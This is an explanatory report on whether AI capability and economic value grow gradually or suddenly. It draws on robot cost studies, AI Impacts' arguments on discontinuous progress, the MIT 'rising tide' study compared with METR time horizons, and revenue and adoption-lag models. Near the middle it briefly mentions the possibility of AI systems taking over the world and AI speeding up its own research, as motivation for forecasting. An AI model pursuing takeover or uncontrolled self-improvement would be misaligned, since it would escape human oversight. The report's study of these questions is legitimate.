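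To calculate the 0.3%, the researchers estimated the annual cost of having robots do the same amount of work as a person. *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか* (中村, 2026), an article in the Japanese trade press, lists purchase, installation, maintenance, electricity and human supervision among the costs. Welding illustrates why the total is so high. A robot can weld, but a welder also positions heavy parts, climbs to hard-to-reach places and inspects the finished joint. Automating all of that would cost about five times as much as the welder. By contrast, robots can do 97% of the work in packing, which is among the occupations where they can compete on cost.

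If robot prices keep falling by about 3% a year, as they have in the past, Anthropic expects the cost-competitive share to take 40 years to reach 10%. Costs would have to fall by about 70% in total. After about seven years, costs would be down 20%, but the share would have risen only to 0.8%. It would then grow about four times as fast over the next 33 years, because there is more work for which robots cost much more than people than work for which they cost only slightly more. The rise would accelerate, but it would be far more gradual than the jump from 0 to 100% in the narrow example.

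The past trend may not last. Anthropic's fastest scenario has costs falling up to four times as fast and reaches 10% around 2040. Palihapitiya notes that the study measures cost per unit of work, so better AI can lower that cost even if the robot's price stays the same, by making the robot faster or less dependent on supervision. Mass production could also lower the price. Tesla has begun early production on a line designed to make a million humanoid robots a year.

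The 34% and the 0.3% are based on ratings of the tasks, the time they take, the robots' abilities and the costs, not on observations of robots at work. Claude helped produce these ratings, and the researchers sometimes inferred ability from examples of similar work. 中村 also notes that the projections hold wages and the content of jobs fixed. If wages fell in occupations that compete with robots, the share would take longer to reach 10%. The exact value of 0.3% is therefore uncertain, but the present share could be as high as 10% only if the costs were wrong by a factor of about three.

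The study also looks back over 50 years. Robots' abilities grew gradually, and each year they became able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't. Wages and employment fell more in the jobs most exposed to robots than in other jobs. This suggests that the index measures something relevant to workers, although these jobs may also have declined for other reasons, such as foreign competition.

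### Thresholds in arguments for sudden progress

Katja Grace of AI Impacts became interested in thresholds because she wanted to know whether advanced AI would let a small group of people or AI systems take over the world. She thought a takeover was possible without a sudden advance, but less likely. Much of the evidence seemed to exist only in private conversations, so she began to collect reasons to expect sudden progress (Grace, 2018, *Will AI see sudden progress?*).

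AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* examines several arguments that involve thresholds. One is that smooth technical progress can have sudden payoffs. Boats may improve gradually, but at some point they become good enough to reach the next island, and AI might become valuable just as abruptly.

Grace's counterargument is that people who expect a large payoff will spend more to reach it. Suppose guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 meters per second, and current guns manage 100. Manufacturers will be willing to build a 500-meter-per-second gun even if it costs nearly a hundred times as much, so bullet speed jumps without a jump in value for money. If this is right, economic measures should be smoother than technical ones. Grace calls the argument theoretical and offers one historical case, nuclear weapons, which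 were a jump in explosive power per unit of mass but not obviously in cost-effectiveness.

For AI, the counterargument works for measures that include cost, but an index of what AI can do at any price would still jump. Developers can often reach a threshold early by paying for more computing, for example by having AI make ten attempts at a job and check each one. AI will then be able to do the job while it is still expensive and become cheaper than people later, so measures that include cost rise more smoothly. Blockworks reports that customers are paying more per token on average as they switch to newer, more expensive models, which is some sign that buyers will pay extra for ability. However, extra spending can't always buy the missing ability, and developers may not know where the threshold is.

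A second argument for a possible jump is specific to AI. People do most of the world's work, so the value of AI could increase greatly when it goes from slightly worse than people to slightly better. Grace replies that people differ in skill and that AI's advantage over them varies from task to task, so there is no single point at which AI overtakes humans. The narrow and wide ranges in the cost example show the effect of this variation. She would reconsider if people turned out to differ very little in some important cognitive ability. Her reply is convincing for the economy as a whole, but less so for a single occupation where everyone does similar work for similar pay.

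Grace also considers that AI has to reach the minimum standard in every skill before it can replace a person, and by then it may be far better than people at some of them. Self-driving cars that are safe enough to use everywhere might be much better than human drivers at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve suddenly when these cars become common. But she argues that people can usually adopt one ability at a time, as drivers did with computer navigation. She admits that this doesn't work for every skill, since a computer's speed doesn't help a driver who still has to steer.

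She also doesn't think that cheap copying creates a jump by itself. Developers can copy a new AI onto many machines, but those machines usually already run a slightly worse one. Copying can amplify an advance that is already sudden, and it makes thresholds more important for software than for robots, which factories must build one at a time. AI Impacts considered the question open, but found none of the arguments convincing enough to expect a large jump, given how rare such jumps are in other technologies.

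### Is a jump in usefulness enough?

One reply to Grace is that it matters little whether the technical progress was smooth, because a quantity that changes smoothly can still produce a sudden change in the result. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the danger of superhuman AI, compares AI to nuclear fission. A nuclear reaction dies out if each neutron leads, on average, to slightly less than one new neutron, and grows if each leads to slightly more than one.

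The reply is right about consequences, since a tax preparer who loses work to AI is no better off because the error rate fell steadily. But the comparison with fission depends on feedback, which most economic thresholds lack. Each round of a chain reaction causes a larger one, whereas AI doesn't get better at anything by becoming cheaper than tax preparers. AI research is the important exception, because AI that takes over more of it could speed up its own improvement. Even then, as Grace notes, each step would be only a little faster than the last, so the result would not strictly be a discontinuity, though it could look much like one. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* similarly distinguishes a discontinuous takeoff from one that is fast but continuous.

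The cause of a jump also affects how much warning people get. Someone who knew in the second year of the 50-step example that errors were halving annually could have predicted the 61% two years ahead. A technical breakthrough that cut the error rate from 4% to 1% in one release would produce the same 61% without that warning. A forecaster can't tell the two cases apart from the completion rate alone, and also needs the error rate and its history. Such predictions are hard to make for real work, because few people know how many steps a job has, how many mistakes someone would catch, or how reliable AI must be before a customer will pay for it.

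## Does AI improve gradually or suddenly across a broad sample of work tasks?

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research group MIT FutureTech, found that AI improved mostly gradually. Workers rated language models' answers to thousands of realistic work assignments. The models did only somewhat worse on tasks that take people days than on tasks that take minutes, and newer models did better on both. The paper calls this pattern a rising tide, as opposed to a crashing wave, in which AI would quickly go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at a narrow set of tasks.

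### How workers rated the answers

The researchers started with O*NET's 18,786 tasks and had GPT-4 estimate how much time a text-only language model could save on each. They kept the 11,768 tasks (63%) with an estimated saving of more than 10%. GPT-5 then turned the task descriptions into specific assignments of up to about 150 words, which had to include all the information a model would need. The July 2026 version of the study covers 6,648 of these tasks.

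In one five-minute assignment, a restaurant's payment system has failed, and the model must write three checks for a table of five, with half-price appetizers and different taxes on food and alcohol. In a one-week assignment, the model must design a nine-month program, on a $150,000 budget, to train future leaders at a manufacturing firm whose staff work three shifts at two sites.

The researchers recruited workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each worker first judged whether the assignment was realistic and representative of the O*NET task, and received a different one if it was not. The worker then rated answers from five of the study's 41 models, without being told that AI had written them, and estimated how long the assignment would take a person. The researchers discarded about 35% of the data because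 of failed attention checks, implausible times and similar problems.

Answers were rated from 1 to 9. A 1 meant someone would have to redo the answer from scratch, and a 4 to 6 meant it was useful but needed edits. A 7 meant it met the minimum requirements and a manager could use it without edits, an 8 meant it matched an average worker's quality, and a 9 meant it was better than that. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. These figures include small and outdated models, so they understate what the best models of 2025 could do.

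### Success and task length

To test for waves, Mertens and colleagues estimated how the chance of success changes with the length of a task:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α + β × log₁₀ T))

Here p is the chance of a rating of at least 7, T is the number of minutes a person would need for the task, α sets the overall level of success, and the slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The July estimates are α = 1.02 and β = −0.27.

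The slope is the change in the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the odds) when a task is ten times as long. A 60% chance of success means odds of 1.5 to 1, or log-odds of 0.405. With the April version's slope of −0.31, a task ten times as long has log-odds of 0.095, or a 52.4% chance of success. With the July slope, the chance falls from 60% to 53.4%.

For comparison, Mertens and colleagues calculated a slope of −1.08 from the data in METR's original time-horizon study. The last column of this table applies that slope to a hypothetical AI with the same success rate on one-hour tasks.

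| Time a person needs | Success with MIT's slope | Success with METR's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 69% | 83% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 63% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 37% |
| 100 hours | 50% | 17% |

Suppose AI improves until it does as well on 100-hour tasks as it used to do on 10-hour tasks. Its success rate on 100-hour tasks then rises by 20 percentage points with METR's slope, but by only 7 with MIT's. A steep slope therefore concentrates the gains on tasks near the limit of AI's ability, while a flat one spreads smaller gains across tasks of all lengths.

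The first version, which Mertens and colleagues released in April, reached the same overall conclusion with less than a third of the evaluations.

| | April version | July version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | More than 3,000 | 6,648 |
| Evaluations | More than 17,000 | 60,845 |
| Slope | −0.31 | −0.27 |
| Time for the failure rate to halve | 2.4 to 3.2 years | 2.2 to 2.8 years |
| Time for the feasible task length to double | 3.8 months | 2.7 months |
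| Projected success on most tasks | 80–95% by 2029 | 88–97% by 2030 |

The slope may have changed partly because the researchers changed the order in which workers saw the answers. Until February 2026, some workers saw them in a fixed order, and the slope for those evaluations is −0.36. After the researchers randomized the order, the slope was −0.24.

### Occupations, model size and release date

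O*NET sorts occupations into 22 job families. The slope is clearly negative in about half of them and statistically indistinguishable from zero in the rest.

| Job family | Success rate | Average task length | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 65.5% | 2.9 hours | −0.39 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | −0.29 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours | −0.28 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours | −0.14 |
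| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | 3.8 hours | −0.06 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours | 0.06 |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | 0.07 |

Installation and repair has the highest success rate only because the study leaves out the physical part of the work, such as tightening bolts, which a model can't do even if it writes a good maintenance plan.

In April, personal care looked like an exception to the rising tide, with a slope of −0.93 based on only 485 evaluations. With 1,770 evaluations, the slope flattened to −0.39. At that slope, making a task ten times as long would lower the success rate from 60% to about 50%, compared with 37% under the April estimate.

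Larger models had a smaller advantage on long tasks than on short ones, while newer models had a similar advantage on both. By the study's estimates, models with more than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, beat smaller ones by about ten percentage points on a six-minute task but by less than six on a 40-hour task. Models released in 2025 beat older ones by about eight points on the six-minute task and nine on the 40-hour task. Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may require extra training in how to combine smaller tasks, which size alone doesn't provide.

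The best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Success rates rose by eight to ten percentage points a year across tasks from five minutes to 24 hours long.

### Why is METR's slope steeper?

METR tests AI mainly on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, but this doesn't seem to explain why its slope differs from the MIT study's. In the MIT study, the slope for computer and mathematical occupations is −0.29, close to the overall figure. METR also includes tasks that take a person only seconds, which AI almost always gets right, but the slope was still −0.99 when Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from METR's data.

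Errors in the workers' time estimates could also make the curve look flatter than it is, because some short tasks would end up among the long ones. Mertens and colleagues calculated that the typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to turn METR's slope into theirs. METR (2026) found that 80% of its researchers' estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, which implies a typical error of about a factor of two. Random error therefore probably explains only part of the difference.

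The form of the work seems more important. METR lets the AI use tools and work through many steps. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a typical long METR task as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. In the MIT study, the model writes one answer of at most 700 words. Mertens and colleagues show that their equation can be derived by treating a task as a chain of steps, and that the slope is flatter if longer tasks add fewer steps that depend on each other. A one-week assignment may add few such steps if the model only has to write a 700-word plan.

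Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit would, if anything, have hurt performance on long tasks and made the slope steeper. They also note that 84% of answers were under 600 words. But if an hour-long assignment and a week-long one receive answers of similar length, the longer one may add less work for the model than the worker's time estimate suggests. A blog post on the April version, *Rising Tides May Not Lift All Boats*, says one week is much too long an estimate for the leadership program.

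Grading may also flatten the curve. METR's tests are automatic, so a single bug can make code fail, whereas a worker grading a plan for a nine-month leadership program can't run it to see what goes wrong. The blog post suggests that workers may have been more charitable, or more tired, when they graded long tasks. The slope was the same for workers who passed every attention check and those who failed one, so carelessness is an unlikely cause, but leniency is still possible.

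Another objection in the post is that "minimally sufficient" work may be useless to an employer who still has to verify it. This is a good reason to doubt the 60% success rate as a measure of automatable work. The objection doesn't undermine the finding of a flat slope, because the slope is also flat for work of average quality (−0.26) and superior quality (−0.21).

Both studies use self-contained tasks that need little background knowledge. METR compares its tasks to work that a new hire or freelancer would do, rather than someone who already knows the project. It also found that AI did worse on messier tasks. If long jobs at real companies depend more on past conversations and unwritten rules than short jobs do, AI's success rate at those companies would fall more steeply with job length than the MIT study found.

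### Broad progress can still be fast

A flat slope shows that progress is broad, but not that it is gradual. If one new model tripled the odds of success on every task, the slope would stay the same, yet success on every task that AI used to get right half the time would jump to 75%. To measure speed, Mertens and colleagues added the model's release date to their equation:

log-odds of success = α + δR + β × log₁₀ T

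R is the release date in years, and δ is the yearly gain in log-odds. For the best models of each quarter, δ is 0.41, so the odds of success grow by about half each year. At that pace, AI would take almost 11 years to go from 10% to 90% success on tasks of a given length.

Both studies find that the length of task AI can do doubles about every three months, but METR's data imply a faster rise in success on a given task. The MIT study estimated a doubling time of 2.7 months, and METR (2026) estimated 89 days for the period since 2024. Success falls more slowly with task length in the MIT data, so even a small gain in success greatly extends the length of task AI can do. With METR's steeper slope, the same doubling time means that success on a given task rises from 10% to 90% in a little over three years. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates instead of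 doubling times.

The evidence for a steady pace covers only six quarters, from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. Separate estimates for each quarter fit the steady trend fairly well, so a large jump during that period is unlikely. Six quarters is too short a period to show how often jumps occur.

Gradual progress could quickly increase the number of tasks that AI does reliably. Suppose a company uses AI only where it succeeds at least 90% of the time. According to the MIT equation, six-minute tasks would reach that standard in late 2027 and 100-hour tasks in early 2030. If tasks differed only in length, nearly all of this work would reach the standard in a little over two years, even though success on each task would have risen slowly. Real tasks also differ in other ways, so they would reach it over a longer period.

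Mertens and colleagues project that AI's success rates will reach 88–97% at minimally sufficient quality, 85–96% at average quality and 78–91% at superior quality by 2030. They consider these projections aggressive because growth in computing power may slow. Near-perfect success at average quality might take until 2035. In an interview for Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, Mertens said that gradual change leaves time to adapt, but that "we see the water rising around everyone, step by step". Workers who move from one kind of text-based task to another may find AI improving there too.

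He also warned that the success rates don't show how much work companies could automate today, because the researchers gave the models all the information they needed and didn't count the cost of using AI.

### Jumps that an average can hide

Average success across many tasks can rise smoothly even if AI learns each task suddenly. For example, if an occupation has 20 tasks and AI goes from 0% to 100% success on two more of them each year, the average rises by ten percentage points a year, about the pace in the MIT study. But a worker who does only one of those tasks would see AI's success rate on it jump from 0% to 100% in a single year.

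METR's data suggest that success often varies from task to task. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows mathematically that a curve of success by task length can't separate differences between tasks from what happens within each task, but repeated attempts at the same task can help. In the MIT study, workers rated one answer per model for each assignment, so a 60% success rate could mean that a model has a 60% chance of succeeding at each task or that it always succeeds at 60% of them.

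The job families are also too broad to show what happened in individual occupations. The legal family's 600 evaluations are spread across 41 models of different ages and cover only about 120 assignments. Even if AI had suddenly mastered one kind of legal document in 2025, the family's average might barely have changed.

The study's choice of tasks may hide other jumps. It excluded 37% of O*NET's tasks because GPT-4 estimated that AI would save little or no time on them. GPT-4 was instructed to consider technology likely to be available within 12 to 24 months, as well as existing technology. Many of the excluded tasks are physical, but others may be tasks that AI could suddenly learn to do. Among the remaining tasks, most success rates in 2024 were already between 44% and 67%, so the study includes few tasks on which AI could have gone from almost always failing to almost always succeeding.

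The newest models in the study date from August 2025, before two of the largest recent gains on other tests. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's time horizon rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The Opus 4.6 estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The best Remote Labor Index score also rose about tenfold during 2026.

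Even a reliable rise in the time horizon can be hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that METR's tasks barely get more difficult for AI as their length increases from two to 30 minutes, but get steadily more difficult beyond that. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

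*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's results. The new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but METR's staff judged none of the AI evaluations designed by the models to be useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So progress in 2026 was less even across kinds of work than the MIT study found it to be across task lengths.

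## Does revenue track capability?

Revenue tracks AI capability only loosely. The combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew about 16-fold between the start of 2025 and August 2026, while their models became much better at professional work. But revenue also depends on prices, competitors, the supply of computing power and which models a developer decides to sell.

The case for using revenue to measure capability is that customers try AI on their own files, judge it by their own standards and can stop paying if it doesn't help. Revenue also measures every use of AI, from tax returns to video games, in one unit. Unlike a test score, it has no 100% ceiling, and it is harder to inflate, because a law firm won't renew its contract just because a model was trained on a benchmark's questions. You and Bye (2026) make this case for Epoch AI in *An update on AI’s most important number*.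 They point out that customers were paying almost $10 billion a month for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and they treat fast revenue growth as evidence that AI has become substantially more useful within months.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* turns to money after rejecting other measures of AI capability, such as time horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 more than doubled the time horizon of Opus 4.5, so if time horizons measured capability directly, that one step would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. Money at least has a unit that people care about, but the essay concedes that what customers will pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them, not how much capability it adds. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* also recommends looking at willingness to pay, as a slower but more meaningful alternative to benchmark scores.

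The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a stronger claim in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, arguing that low revenue shows that models lack important abilities and that slow adoption is mostly an excuse. He reasons that companies hire people all the time, and that an AI with all the abilities of an office worker would be easier to bring in than a new employee because it could read the company's messages and files in minutes. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so Patel expects that customers would quickly spend trillions on such an AI.

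Patel's argument works well for an AI that can do whole jobs. But companies have to reorganize work around an AI that can do only half the tasks in each job, so its revenue could stay low for years. Low revenue is therefore good evidence that AI can't yet replace knowledge workers, but weak evidence about how capable it has become. Patel expected models to start earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market was already approaching $200 billion a year by August 2026.

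Some forecasters extend the revenue trend until AI earns most of the world's income. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) starts from annual revenue of $20 billion, multiplies it by 4.1 each year, and reaches $100 trillion around the end of 2031. Its forecasters give this result some weight but prefer to extrapolate benchmarks, because revenue trends often change and it is unclear what level of revenue would indicate AGI.

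### Price times quantity

Revenue is the price of a product multiplied by the quantity sold. Suppose a developer charges $10 per task and sells a million tasks a year, for $10 million. It then releases a better model, charges $1 per task, and sells five million. Revenue halves to $5 million, although AI now does five times as many tasks and does them better.

The result depends on how strongly customers respond to the price. Economists describe this with the price elasticity of demand, ε. If the elasticity is constant, quantity changes in proportion to price⁻ᵋ, so

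revenue ∝ price¹⁻ᵋ

| Elasticity | Use after a tenfold price cut | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 times as much | Half |
| 1.0 | 10 times as much | Unchanged |
| 1.3 | 20 times as much | Double |

The same technical advance can therefore halve revenue in one market and double it in another.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for AI at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or at least threefold a year. Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic still tripled in 2024. If their customers' prices fell at the same pace, the amount of AI work those customers bought, at constant quality, grew about tenfold that year, and revenue alone would not reflect most of that growth.

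Dividing revenue by a quality-adjusted price would correct for this, but it requires deciding when two models perform equally well. Epoch AI uses benchmarks to judge this, so the corrected figure depends on the tests that revenue was supposed to replace.

### Rivals, subsidies and scarce computing

Competition can greatly change an AI's revenue even if its capabilities stay the same. In the earlier tax preparation example, each return cost $150 in labor, and AI reduced that to $10 of checking plus $5 of computing. An office would therefore pay up to $140 for the AI's work on each return. A developer with no competitors could charge nearly that much and earn almost $140 million a year from a million returns. If a rival offered equally good software, competition could push the price toward $5, and the two companies would share about $5 million. Total revenue would fall by a factor of about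 28, even though twice as many systems could prepare tax returns.

Competition between developers also affects how much revenue each one gets. Casual subscribers tend to stay even when a competitor's product is slightly better, according to a remark accompanying *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, but many businesses connect their own software to a model and can easily switch to another developer's. A small lead in capability can therefore bring a company a large gain in revenue at another's expense. Adding the developers' revenues together removes the effect of switching, but not the effect of price competition.

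Developers can also sell below cost. Suppose a $100 subscription lets customers use $300 worth of computing, with investors covering the difference. If the developer raises the price to $300 and half the subscribers stay, its revenue rises by 50%, even though the model is the same and has fewer customers. The essay on y-axes lists subsidized demand among the reasons to distrust economic indicators. It also lists circular financing, in which suppliers invest in companies that then buy from them.

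Finally, a developer can't sell more answers than its computers can produce. If it splits its computing power equally between customers and research, moving half of the research share to customers lets it sell 50% more without a better model. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raises this issue for Anthropic, which had less computing power than OpenAI. To overtake OpenAI by as much as the trend implied, Anthropic would have had to take computing power from research or earn much higher margins.

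A very good model can run into this limit quickly. Asplund recounts in *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle* that demand for Claude Opus 4.6 was so high that the service got worse and Anthropic tightened its usage limits. Software developers then moved back to OpenAI for GPT-5.5. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has since committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing, and thinks the company will need more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that the two companies can grow for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's AI computing, after which further scaling would require an economic transformation.

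### The revenue record

Most revenue figures for AI companies are run rates, which extrapolate recent revenue to a full year. A company that takes in $2 billion in a month has a run rate of $24 billion.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Major releases since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | $5.5 billion | $1 billion | |
| August 2025 | $13 billion | | o3 (April), GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 (August) |
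| End of 2025 | $20 billion | $9 billion | Claude Opus 4.5 (November), GPT-5.2 (December) |
| Early April 2026 | About $24 billion | $30 billion | Claude Opus 4.6 (February) |
| July–August 2026 | Over $40 billion | $65 billion | GPT-5.5 (April), Claude Fable 5 (June), GPT-5.6 (July) |

The April figures come from company statements in SaaStr's *Anthropic Just Passed OpenAI in Revenue* (2026), and OpenAI's year-end figure is from Asplund. The others are from You and Bye. OpenAI's first figure is the two companies' combined total minus Anthropic's revenue. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which charts similar data, treats such figures as indicating direction rather than precise amounts.

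The two columns also follow different accounting rules. When a customer buys access through a cloud platform, Anthropic records the full payment, while OpenAI records only what the platform passes on. If the platform passed on $40 of a $100 sale, Anthropic would report $100 in revenue and OpenAI would report $40.

According to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026), Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, 14 times the $1.16 billion of a year earlier. If the run rate had grown smoothly between the table's figures, revenue for the half-year would have been about $14 billion, so the earlier reports don't seem exaggerated.

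The filing also illustrates why profit is a worse measure than revenue. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion. Mowshowitz attributes the loss to a rise in Anthropic's stock, which forced the company to revalue notes that were effectively shares already. Anthropic's cash flow for the half-year was positive, at $3.9 billion. Under a profit-based definition of AGI, the loss would have moved Anthropic further from the goal, even though it resulted from investors valuing the company more highly.

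### Did growth change when new models came out?

The clearest change in revenue growth followed the release of Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's revenue run rate doubled about every 3.8 months in 2025, in less than two months during the first quarter of 2026, and about every 3.5 months from April to July. OpenAI's grew by only about a fifth in that first quarter, then by two thirds between April and August, after the release of GPT-5.5. Part of OpenAI's later growth may have come from Anthropic's shortage of computing power.

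Revenue shows no visible change at GPT-5's release in August 2025, but the figures are too far apart in time to show a change that lasted only a few weeks. Before Anthropic overtook OpenAI, Epoch AI fitted an exponential curve to each company's revenue since it passed $1 billion a year. The curves fit very well, with growth of about tenfold a year for Anthropic and 3.4-fold for OpenAI. Epoch AI found weak evidence of one break in trend, a slowdown in Anthropic's growth to about sevenfold a year after July 2025. A good fit doesn't rule out smaller changes, since almost any series that grows this fast lies close to an exponential curve.

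You and Bye suggest that coding agents passed a critical threshold around the time of Opus 4.5, and that the effect may be temporary. They compare it to the effect of ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI's revenue was $28 million in 2022 and reached an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023, after the company launched ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth then slowed to threefold. Revenue surged partly because people found ChatGPT easy to use, so the surge overstates how much the underlying models had improved.

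The same may be true of coding agents. The essay on y-axes notes that they changed the way many programmers work, yet METR's time horizons stayed on trend through Opus 4.5. Revenue may have reflected an advance in usefulness that the tests didn't detect. Or earlier models may already have been good enough, and the surge came when products and programmers' habits caught up. We can't tell from revenue which explanation is right.

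The surge was also not a jump by AI Impacts' definition, which requires a moderate jump to be ten years ahead of the trend. The two companies' combined run rate grew 4.7-fold in 2025, from $6.5 billion to $30 billion, and reached $105 billion by August 2026. At the 2025 pace, the growth from $30 billion to $105 billion would have taken almost ten months. It took about seven and a half, so revenue was about two months ahead of the exponential trend and about two and a half years ahead of a linear one.

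A jump equal to ten years of growth at the 2025 rate is practically impossible on this measure, because it would multiply revenue about five million times. The world economy is only about a thousand times larger than $105 billion, so revenue growing at that rate would match it in about four and a half years. Revenue has no ceiling in principle, but a jump much larger than that would now require the economy itself to grow enormously.

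Revenue growth can also slow while capability rises quickly. You and Bye estimate that the combined run rate almost doubled in the first quarter of 2026 but took about four months to double again, though they warn that the dates and amounts are uncertain. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, which made a large advance on the Remote Labor Index. Limited computing power, competition or adoption lags could explain why revenue growth slowed anyway, and revenue might still catch up. You and Bye expect that even if models stopped improving, revenue would keep growing for a while as more people started using them.

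### Value that users don't pay for

Consumer surplus is the value users receive beyond what they pay. If someone would pay up to $30 a month for a chatbot that costs $20, the developer earns $20 and the user gains a $10 surplus. If competition cuts the price to $2, the developer's revenue falls by 90% and the surplus rises to $28, but the chatbot is still worth $30 to the user.

Stanford HAI reports an estimate by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that generative AI gave Americans a surplus of $172 billion a year in early 2026, up from $112 billion a year earlier. The researchers ran online choice experiments with 1,400 people in 2025 and 2,000 in 2026. They asked users how much money they would accept to give up all generative AI tools for a month. The average in 2026 was $125, and about 115 million American adults used the tools:

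115 million users × $125 × 12 months ≈ $172 billion

The median user would have accepted only $11.40. If every user valued AI at that amount, the total would be about $16 billion, so most of the estimate comes from a minority who value AI highly. The median more than tripled in a year, from $3.40, while the average rose by 27%. Stanford HAI considers broader and deeper model capabilities a plausible cause. But the number of users also rose by 21%, which accounts for a little under half of the growth in the total.

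Consumer surplus includes the value of free services, which revenue leaves out, and it can rise when prices fall. But it doesn't measure capability, because people can become more dependent on a tool that hasn't changed, and they can't put a price on abilities they have never tried. The question also covers all generative AI tools at once, so the answers don't show how much any one model added.

The estimate does show that revenue could be an unreliable proxy for value. Stanford HAI says the surplus far exceeds US revenue from generative AI, and cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators have historically captured about 3% of the total benefits of major technologies. If AI developers' share rose from 3% to 6%, their revenue would double even if the value AI created stayed the same.

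### Models that are not for sale

Revenue does not reflect abilities that a developer keeps off the market. Because of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, Anthropic limited access in April 2026 to selected organizations, which could use the model to secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, although the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Most customers could not buy a model of this class until June 9, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Sales in April and May could therefore reflect little of the advance.

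The gap may have grown since then. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely, and some were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

Developers may also have a commercial reason to keep a model off the market. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to improve AI. If a model is more valuable for research than as a product, a developer with limited computing power may use it for research instead of selling access to it. Current revenue could then fall because the model is so capable. The research may raise revenue later through better products, but some results, such as mathematical proofs, have no market price.

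One possible remedy is to estimate what a developer could charge if it sold the model. An unreleased model would then have a value above zero, and the estimate could rise as soon as the model existed. But the tax software could sell for anything from $5 to nearly $140 per return, depending on whether a rival had an equally good product. The value of a model like Mythos Preview also depends on who else has it, since a company will pay more to find its own security flaws if attackers can use the same model.

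A fairer comparison would keep those conditions fixed and estimate how much the same customers would pay for the new model if the old one remained available and computing power were unlimited. Even then, the amount would depend on the customers' work. If the old model already prepared a tax office's returns perfectly, the office would pay nothing extra for a model that could also design bridges, while an engineering firm might pay a great deal.

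Customers also can't value a secret model without trying it. The developer would have to let them test it, or test it on their kind of work itself and estimate how much labor it could save. The second method amounts to calculating a wage-weighted automatable share, so the price would be derived from what the model can do.

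## How much do adoption lags smooth measured value?

Adoption lags can hide most of a jump in capability at first. If users take five years on average to start using an advance, only 18% of its value shows up after one year, compared with 86% if they take six months.

These figures come from a simple model in which measured value is the sum of past capability gains, each multiplied by the fraction of users who have since adopted it:

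measured value at time t = Σ gᵢ × F(t − tᵢ), where F(s) = 1 − e^(−s/L)

Here gᵢ is the value a gain would add if everyone used it, tᵢ is the date of the gain, F(s) is the fraction of users who adopt it within s years, and L is the average lag in years. The exponential form means that each year the same fraction of the users who haven't yet adopted the gain do so. For an average lag of five years, that fraction is 18%.

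The table compares a single jump with the same total gain spread over five equal annual steps, with the first step on the date of the jump.

| Years since the jump | Jump, five-year lag | Five steps, five-year lag | Jump, six-month lag | Five steps, six-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 4% | 86% | 17% |
| 2 | 33% | 10% | 98% | 37% |
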